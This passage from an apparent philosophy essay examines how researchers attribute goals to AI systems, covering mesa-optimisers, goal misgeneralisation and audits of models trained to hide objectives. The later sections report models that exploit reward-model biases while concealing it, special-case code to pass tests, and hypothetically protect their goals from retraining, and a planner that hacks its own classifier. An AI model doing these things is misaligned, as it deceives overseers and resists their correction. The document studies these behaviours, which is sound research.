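Researchers can use interventions to test whether a network carries out a whole algorithm, as well as whether it uses a single piece of information. The algorithm might store the charger's position, compare it with the robot's own, and turn the robot towards the charger. To test this, researchers need a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They run the robot in one room with the charger on the left and in another with the charger on the right. They then take the part of the second run's activations that the map assigns to "charger's position" and use it to replace the corresponding part in the first run. If the network carries out the algorithm and the map is correct, the robot should turn right. The success rate over many such swaps measures how well the algorithm and the map fit the network.

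*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this test becomes trivial if the map can take any form. It reports success rates of over 80% with nonlinear maps, even on untrained networks with random weights. The problem resembles Putnam's claim that a rock implements every automaton, because in both cases the interpreter's scheme supplies the structure that the system seems to have.

For example, suppose that one activation records whether the green lamp is on, and another records whether the red lamp is on. A nonlinear map can combine them into a variable for "exactly one lamp is on", although the network may never compute that variable. No linear map with a single threshold can do this. The sum of the two activations, for instance, is 0, 1 or 2, and a single threshold cannot separate 1 from both 0 and 2.

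Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. This assumes that networks store the features that matter as directions in the space of activations. The assumption has some justification because each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so it can immediately use a feature stored this way. But the assumption may be false of a particular network, in which case researchers who rely on it will miss features stored in other ways.

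How well the model in the maze study represented the grid depends on whether we trust only linear probes or nonlinear ones too. Linear probes could barely recover the grid at the layer and tokens that the researchers examined. Nonlinear probes recovered it fairly well, but they may have constructed part of the map themselves. There were no successful interventions at that layer, which might have settled the matter.

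### A log of an AI system's thoughts

Chalmers thinks that interpretability research should aim at *thought logging*, which means recording an AI system's propositional attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log might begin with the goal of winning the game, followed by a judgement, held with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win. The log would then record the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A fuller log would also give the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

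No log could list every attitude, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or most important. He expects the project to take decades and finds limitations in every current method.

Probing requires a separate classifier for each proposition, trained on examples in which researchers already know whether it is true. Sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into a much longer list of features, most of them inactive at any one time, can find features that nobody thought to look for. One feature in a Claude model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. But these features usually correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions, and they do not clearly separate one attitude from another. A feature that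 is active when a model flatters its user might represent the goal of flattering, or might just accompany flattery. A model's written reasoning already consists of propositions, but it often misstates or omits the model's real reasons.

Goals are especially difficult to probe for. Chalmers observes that it is not obvious how to do so without independent information about what a system's goals are. Researchers can label a grid by looking at it, but they have no comparable way to label a goal. They could instruct a model to pursue wealth in some runs and safety in others, as Starace and Soule did with their simulated characters, and train a probe to tell the runs apart. But the probe might detect the instruction, whether or not the model had adopted the goal.

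A log based only on a network's internal states would also omit any content that depends on the network's surroundings or history. Chalmers suggests that the interpreter either include facts about the environment or use narrower descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". With narrower descriptions, the two robots with identical weights would have identical logs, which might record only the goal of reaching the thing that used to bring reward.

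### Is it easier to look inside?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein compare two ways to decide whether language models have beliefs and desires. An interpretationist has to find stable patterns in what models do, while a representationalist has to find internal representations with the right functional roles. Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist's task is easier, because behavioural evidence is much more limited for models than for people, but "we have perfect internal access to LLMs".

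Researchers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain, but this access does not by itself reveal what the numbers represent. The maze researchers had every activation of GPT-OSS-20B and still could not establish which ones the model used as its map.

Behavioural evidence is also less limited than it used to be. Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that break a programming task into steps, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. They hesitate to attribute desires to these agents because the goals come from a user's prompt, each session starts afresh, and the agents' tendencies may reflect a mix of competing influences. Examining the agents' activations could help with the last doubt by showing whether one state or many produce the behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a representation may not be a belief at all if it does not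 guide behaviour consistently across prompts, so representationalists need behavioural evidence as well.

Friedman and Duede argue that current probes cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Accepted claims guide what she says, fit together and cover many subjects, so acceptance could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what we accept depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that only a system's behaviour in varied contexts can rule out alternatives to belief such as acceptance. With a language model, researchers can vary the instructions,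 the available tools and the earlier conversation.

They support this with an example from neuroscience. Some fish find their way by generating weak electric fields, and scientists had mapped how the fish's nervous systems respond to signals that cover the whole body. When the scientists watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals mostly came from other fish, while prey produced much narrower ones. This observation led them to test narrow signals, and they discovered a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that the earlier experiments had missed.

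Their point about contexts is convincing. A probe trained and tested on isolated sentences cannot show how a state responds to changes in the stakes. But it doesn't follow that behaviour alone can separate belief from acceptance. Suppose an agent is 90% confident that a file is a spare copy. Deleting a spare copy has a value of 1 to the agent, and deleting the only copy has a value of −5. The expected value of deleting the file is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so the agent deletes it. If deleting the only copy has a value of −50 instead, the expected value is −4.1, and the agent keeps the file. Its belief is the same in both cases. An agent that merely accepted that the file was a spare copy, and stopped accepting it when the stakes rose, could behave the same way.

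Using a probe in both situations could help researchers tell these agents apart. They would first need to add and remove evidence about the file to check that the probe tracks the agent's confidence. They could then raise the stakes without changing the evidence. The state would be behaving like a belief if the reading stayed near 90% while the agent changed its mind about deleting the file, and like acceptance if the reading fell with the stakes.

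## Whether an inner objective settles what a system's goal is

Suppose the engineers find a component in the robot's network that generates several possible routes, scores each one, and sends the robot along the highest-scoring route. On one view, the robot's real goal is whatever this component scores highly, and its behaviour merely follows from that goal. Many researchers who worry about AI systems with unintended goals picture such systems this way.

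### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. Block's conversing machine is not an optimiser either, because it never scores the replies it finds.

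Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights for those that do well on the task. Sometimes the network it finds also runs a search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a learned optimiser a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective of its search the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective can differ from the objective the programmers used in training. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward there whether its objective was to reach a door or to reach something red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent whose objective was to reach something red would ignore the doors and navigate just as skilfully to the red objects.

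Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's mesa-objective from its *behavioural objective*, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every policy fits some reward function, so even a brick has a behavioural objective. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimiser's behavioural objective to be more informative, because its search keeps selecting for the same thing in new situations. But they assume this, and admit that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent objectives.

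The definition also leaves open what the objective represents. Suppose the robot's scorer receives a predicted camera image of the end of each route and gives a high score to images that contain a green lamp. The engineers could specify this function exactly and still not know whether a high score represents a lamp or a place to charge. They would know what the search selects, but they would need a theory of content to interpret the score, just as they did for G.

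### The goal slot

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a stronger assumption that often accompanies this picture. People who discuss AI risk tend to divide a system into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which consists of the system's knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. On this assumption, changing the goal would redirect the engine without altering it, much as entering a new destination redirects a satnav.

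Carlsmith calls this "clean" goal-directedness. In a "messy" system, a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires makes the system appear to have a goal, and its goals, beliefs and abilities aren't sharply separated. He suspects people are somewhere in the middle. We can work out how to do almost any task someone describes to us, which suggests a general engine. But someone may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and a bond trader may succeed by rules of thumb that would fail in another market.

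Abilities and values can also depend on each other. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a compassionate animal rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He would probably do the job less well than an equally capable person who enjoyed it, because his compassion would keep interfering with the work. Nobody could replace his goals with the other person's without changing anything else about him.

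Carlsmith considers it a very open question whether AI systems will be clean in this sense. He also thinks confusion about goal-directedness is one of the most likely ways the whole debate about AI alignment could be misguided.

### The case against goal realism

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the goal slot while replying to an argument that training is likely to produce schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. The argument is that a great many goals could motivate scheming, while only fairly specific goals would make a system behave well without it. Belrose and Pope object that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet networks trained on 992 addition problems do learn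 to solve others.

A defender could reply that we should count possible goals instead of possible behaviours, because goals are more fundamental and explain behaviour. Belrose and Pope call this assumption *goal realism*. They instead defend *goal reductionism*, the view that a system learns many habits triggered by different contexts, and that we may then describe the resulting behaviour as the pursuit of a goal. They count Dennett as an ally, although he regards the patterns described this way as real.

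One of their arguments is that goal slots are inefficient. A system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that was useless for its present one, and could not use shortcuts that work only for that goal. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from separately trained, reusable parts.

This is a good reason not to expect a perfectly general slot, but it doesn't show that training produces no separate parts. Evolution also shaped whole organisms, and they have distinct organs such as hearts and livers. Whether a goal slot is worth having also depends on the task. A network that solves one kind of maze gains little from one, whereas an assistant that has to do whatever its users ask needs some way to direct the same abilities to different ends. But a place to store the user's request need not contain any lasting goal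 of the assistant's own.

Another argument concerns Fodor's claim that natural selection could not determine whether a frog aims at flies or at black dots. He concluded that the theory of natural selection was in trouble. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, blame his assumption that the frog has a perfectly determinate inner goal. They think real representations are always fuzzy, and that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

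But a goal realist can accept fuzzy contents, and both Millikan and Neander appeal to natural selection to explain the frog's state. The phrase "likely to meet" also obscures the practical problem. The robot behaved well in every situation that its training made likely, and the engineers had reason to ask about its goal only when they moved the charger.

### The hospital planner

In their most interesting argument, Belrose and Pope grant that a system may contain an explicit objective and a search. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation, a classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that "minimise the risk of a lawsuit" need not be a good description of the planner's overall goal.

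Suppose, for example, that each proposal is normal surgery with probability 90%, endless cleaning of the operating room with probability 9.9%, and hacking the computer that runs the classifier with probability 0.1%. The classifier puts the lawsuit risk at 0.05 for surgery, 0.01 for cleaning and 0.2 for hacking. The system then chooses cleaning whenever it is among the proposals, which happens with probability 1 − 0.901*ᴺ* for *N* independent proposals. It chooses hacking only if every proposal is hacking.

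The table compares this classifier with one that has a blind spot, using a hacking risk of 0.001. Hacking is then selected whenever it appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999*ᴺ*.

| Proposals | Cleaning wins, if hacking scores 0.2 | Hacking wins, if it scores 0.2 | Cleaning wins, if hacking scores 0.001 | Hacking wins, if it scores 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
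| 10 | 65% | Almost never | 64% | 1% |
| 50 | 99.5% | Almost never | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Almost always | Almost never | 37% | 63% |

The figures for the original classifier support Belrose and Pope. The objective is the same in every row, but the hospital usually operates when there is one proposal and hardly ever when there are fifty. More search only makes the system better at finding plans that the classifier misjudges. It doesn't make the system better at avoiding lawsuits, since patients who never got their operations might well sue. Belrose and Pope compare the score to new evidence that adjusts the language model's initial probabilities, and this describes the planner well when there are only a few proposals.

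As the number of proposals grows, however, those initial probabilities matter less. With enough proposals, the planner almost always picks the lowest-scoring plan that the language model could ever suggest. A realist can therefore say that the planner's goal is a low score, and that calling this goal "few lawsuits" was a mistake.

Belrose and Pope also claim that no amount of search would lead such a system to hack its own computer, because nothing in the past cases would have taught the classifier to give that plan an extreme score. The last column shows what happens if the classifier does mistakenly give a plan an extreme score. A plan that the language model proposes once in a thousand times becomes the most likely outcome with a thousand proposals. A realist may conclude that the inner objective can produce behaviour that nobody would have predicted from the system's habits. But if the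 language model proposed hacking only once in a billion times, the search would need about 700 million proposals to have an even chance of choosing it.

Belrose and Pope can still answer that the label "lawsuit risk" did not help anyone to predict the hacking. To predict it, we need the actual scores and the probability of each proposal, and once we have those, it is unclear what calling the score the system's goal would add. They acknowledge that a real inner optimiser would hardly rely on one round of random proposals, but think that any other method would have biases of its own, which would make its behaviour follow its score even less closely. This does not follow, because a method that improved promising plans step by step might find a rare plan with an extreme score much sooner than random proposals would, and so follow the score more closely.

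### Reducing goals to mechanisms

Someone who wants to reduce goals to something more basic could choose an inner mechanism instead of behaviour, as Lewis did when he identified a desire with whichever state fills the right role. Belrose and Pope consider this option in a footnote and answer that goals *supervene* on behaviour, meaning that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would change in some possible situation. They say a change of goal that made no such difference would have no practical consequences. They take this to indicate that behaviour is the more basic of the two.

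By the same reasoning, though, mechanisms are more basic than behaviour, since a system's dispositions cannot change unless its mechanism does. Inner differences can also matter in practice when behaviour is the same. The robot with a permanently wrong map and the robot that steers towards green light would make the same trips in every room, but an engineer could get the first to its charger by moving a mark on its map. If such repairs count as possible situations, "behaviour" includes how a system responds to changes in its own parts, and goal reductionism becomes hard to distinguish from functionalism.

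The same footnote adds that a change in an agent's surroundings may change its goal while its brain stays the same. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about behaviour. Two robots with identical weights could then have different goals because of their histories, yet they would move identically in every room. Belrose and Pope could describe the movements differently, as going to a charger in one case and to a lamp in the other, but those descriptions would already include the goal.

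Attributing a goal to a system can also let us predict behaviour that a list of its habits would not. Suppose a chess program has never promoted a pawn to a knight, which is rarely a good move. Its past habits give no reason to expect that move, but if the program is trying to win, we should expect it to promote to a knight when doing so wins. A reductionist can fairly reply that we talk about goals in order to have a short description that yields such predictions. But the reductionist can then no longer treat the goal as an optional label, because the prediction is right or wrong whether or not anyone adopts the label.

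A goal also doesn't have to be precise to matter. A very capable machine's goal might be indeterminate between *more flies* and *more small, dark, flying things*. If the machine fills a city with flies, it achieves both, and the residents have no reason to care which was its goal. Indeterminacy makes a practical difference only when the candidate goals are best achieved by different actions. The imprecision of real representations therefore shouldn't reassure us if every candidate is harmful, although it isn't evidence that a system will pursue any of them as relentlessly as this machine does.

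### Can anyone measure a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that either behaviour or internal states can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness. They begin with a behavioural measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimises for that goal.

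One problem is that a system may be unable to affect whether the goal is achieved. If a mouse is in a maze with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. MacDermott and colleagues assign such a mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available there, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. But this seems to be a limit of one experiment, since the researchers could add cheese and measure again.

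Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and any test that separates two descriptions leaves others that it can't separate. Goals are also harder to infer when other agents are present. A mouse that walks away from the cheese while another mouse watches may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell, so an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other. The amount of computation this takes grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

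Rajcic and Søgaard argue against internal measures of goals because different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. For example, a mouse might search for cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

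This experiment is weak evidence about goals. The networks only sorted points into two classes, and nothing about them resembles a desire. We can also reorder a network's hidden units without changing what it computes, so two networks that do the same thing may have very different lists of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the limitations of their probes might explain the result. A probe of the networks' activations on well-chosen inputs would have been a fairer test.

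They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a system fits the observer's model, and recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations. Their examples show that every measure relies on assumptions, but this does not imply that there is nothing to measure, just as underdetermination does not imply indeterminacy.

### The coin and the cheese

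In one of the best-known experiments on unintended goals, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a simple video game level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, often in passing, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, which suggests that the coin mattered little.

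Langosco and colleagues defined the agent's goal by its behaviour. In a small grid world, they compared a path's probability for an agent pursuing some reward with its probability for a policy with no goal. Their method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that kept going to the goal's old location, and 0.067 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

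They also looked at the critic, a part of the network that learns to estimate future reward and is used to train the actor, the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimate was high near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from where the critic's estimate was highest. Someone who had treated the critic's estimate as the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

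This is a useful warning about inner scores, but not a counterexample to the 2019 definition, because the trained actor chooses its moves without using the critic. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate a learned optimiser.

The agent's goal was easy to correct. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those training levels, so the results support Belrose and Pope's claim that training does not select at random among the goals that fit.

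Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the inside of a similar agent, which had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances in each maze. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese, rather like Carlsmith's person who wants a cookie only when she sees the jar.

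In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels, each a grid of activations, tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the agent's most likely move at a crucial junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could often send the agent to a new part of the maze by raising a single activation out of 32,768. But they had trouble sending it to some places, and moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network probably had other ways to track the cheese.

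Mini and colleagues describe this as finding and redirecting the agent's goal, but by the intervention test from the discussion of causal roles, it looks more like changing a belief. The agent went to an empty square as it would have gone to cheese, just as the robot follows a mark on its map. To edit a goal slot, the researchers would have had to make the agent seek something other than cheese, wherever that thing was.

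In more recent maze experiments, Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes. Most learned to reach one kind of object and then another. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes, and scored each object so that a larger difference meant a stronger preference. The scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked.

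Brown and Young could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history, using a simple model with a few variables that change as training rewards some choices over others. This is roughly the kind of research that Belrose and Pope recommend, because it explains goals by training and behaviour without looking for a goal inside the network. But the preferences were coherent even in situations where training had not required coherence. A realist could take this as a sign of a common internal cause, though the experiment did not identify one.

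### A network that searches

The network that plays Sokoban is a better candidate for a learned optimiser. Bush and colleagues tested its plans in hand-made levels that it could solve by a short or a long route. By adding vectors from their probes to its activations, they made the player take the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors. They made it push a box the long way in 56% to 81% of cases.

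Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out in more detail how a network of the same type plans. In certain channels, a high activation at a square means that a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, cuts back those that hit an obstacle, and lets the stronger of two competing paths suppress the weaker. Erasing the memory of 37 of these channels, chosen at random, caused a 41.3% drop in the rate at which the network solved puzzles, compared with a 10.5% drop for the 37 channels that did not store paths.

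Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimisers exist. They regard the activations along a path as something like the network's own estimate of the path's value. Each step in training carried a penalty of 0.1 points, so a longer path should be worth less, but the activations do not reflect a path's length. The network still tends to choose short paths, because they usually link a box to a target before longer ones do. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

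Both sides of the dispute can use this result. The network compares and revises plans, so it has more than a set of separate habits, and researchers can change its behaviour by changing those plans. But anyone who inferred its goal from the path values alone would miss its preference for short routes, which comes from how it searches. As with the hospital planner, we need to know both the score and the search method to predict what the system does.

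### Models trained to hide an objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues set up an "auditing game" in 2025 to test whether anyone could discover an unknown goal in a language model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that grades answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Teams that did not know the objective then tried to discover it with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded and that the one without access to the training data failed.

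*Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a version of this model that never identified its misbehaviour when asked to review its own answers. Its developers had trained it not to admit the misbehaviour. But other researchers trained a second persona to report honestly using the model's internal states, and this persona named the particular bias that the model had exploited. The model therefore contained information about its objective that it did not disclose.

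To compare methods more systematically, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which used another model to write many texts for the investigated model to continue.

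Tools that used the models' activations did worse than the best prompting tools. They helped somewhat with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only if the training against confession was weaker. When that training was stronger, they made the agent slightly less successful on average. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but could not interpret it. One model secretly wrote code that worked only for the test cases, and its internal features clearly pointed to programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

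Internal methods have done better in other tests. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This model recovered hidden information better than earlier internal methods on all three tasks, and did at least as well as the best prompting methods on two. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models objectives such as promoting an imaginary brand of mousse. In all six runs, the top-ranked internal feature matched the planted objective.

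But the researchers found those features by analysing full conversations, in which the models were already promoting the mousse. A feature could come first because it represents mousse, even if it doesn't represent a goal of promoting mousse. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers could suppress the feature and check whether the model stopped promoting the brand but could still answer questions about it.

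All these audits also rely on the researchers knowing the right answer in advance, because they planted it. A guess counts as correct if it matches the behaviour they trained for, so the standard for correctness is a fact about the model's history and behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces. If so, the audits may overstate how easily we could find a goal that nobody intended.

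### Goals in written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of this reasoning mentions goals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite studies of these reasoning logs in which language-model agents formed goals that departed from their instructions. Suppose a model in training writes that its answers will shape later models, and that it should therefore protect the goals its developers want those models to have.

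Belrose and Pope argued that one obstacle to scheming is that it involves chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement in a shallow network. Written reasoning would remove this obstacle, because a model that writes down each step can take many more steps than its layers alone would allow. This would not make the model a schemer, since it believes that its developers share the goals it is protecting.

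Written reasoning is easier to interpret than a list of activations because English words already have meanings, but it still leaves open what the model wants. The model in this example might want whatever its developers want, or it might want particular goals to survive and also believe that the developers approve of them. Researchers could test this by telling it that the developers had changed their minds. It should stop protecting the old goals if it wants whatever the developers want, but might continue if it is attached to the goals themselves.

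A model's reasoning is harder to interpret when the model does not act on its conclusion. Suppose a model in training considers giving the expected answer to a question instead of the one it believes is right. It reasons that a low grade for its honest answer might teach it to be less honest in future. It then dismisses that thought but chooses the expected answer anyway.

If the thought did cause the answer, the model's goal was not simply to be honest. An agent that wanted to answer honestly now would have given the answer it believed right, while one that wanted its later versions to be honest might have given the other. The word "honesty" in the reasoning fits both goals, and only the model's choice of answer suggests which it had.

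But the thought may not have caused the answer. The model might have given the expected answer because similar ones had earned reward before, or because it now treated that answer as correct. Researchers could rerun the episode many times with the thought removed, or with a statement that the answer would not affect training. If the model then chose the expected answer less often, the thought probably influenced its original answer. However, the added statement might work as an instruction, as a similar statement might have in Anthropic's tests of the earlier security incidents.

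Rajcic and Søgaard add that reading such logs by hand is subjective, and that an episode in a test may reveal little about how a system behaves in normal use. Researchers cannot tell from a single piece of reasoning whether a model protects its goals from training. They would have to check whether it acts to protect them across many cases.
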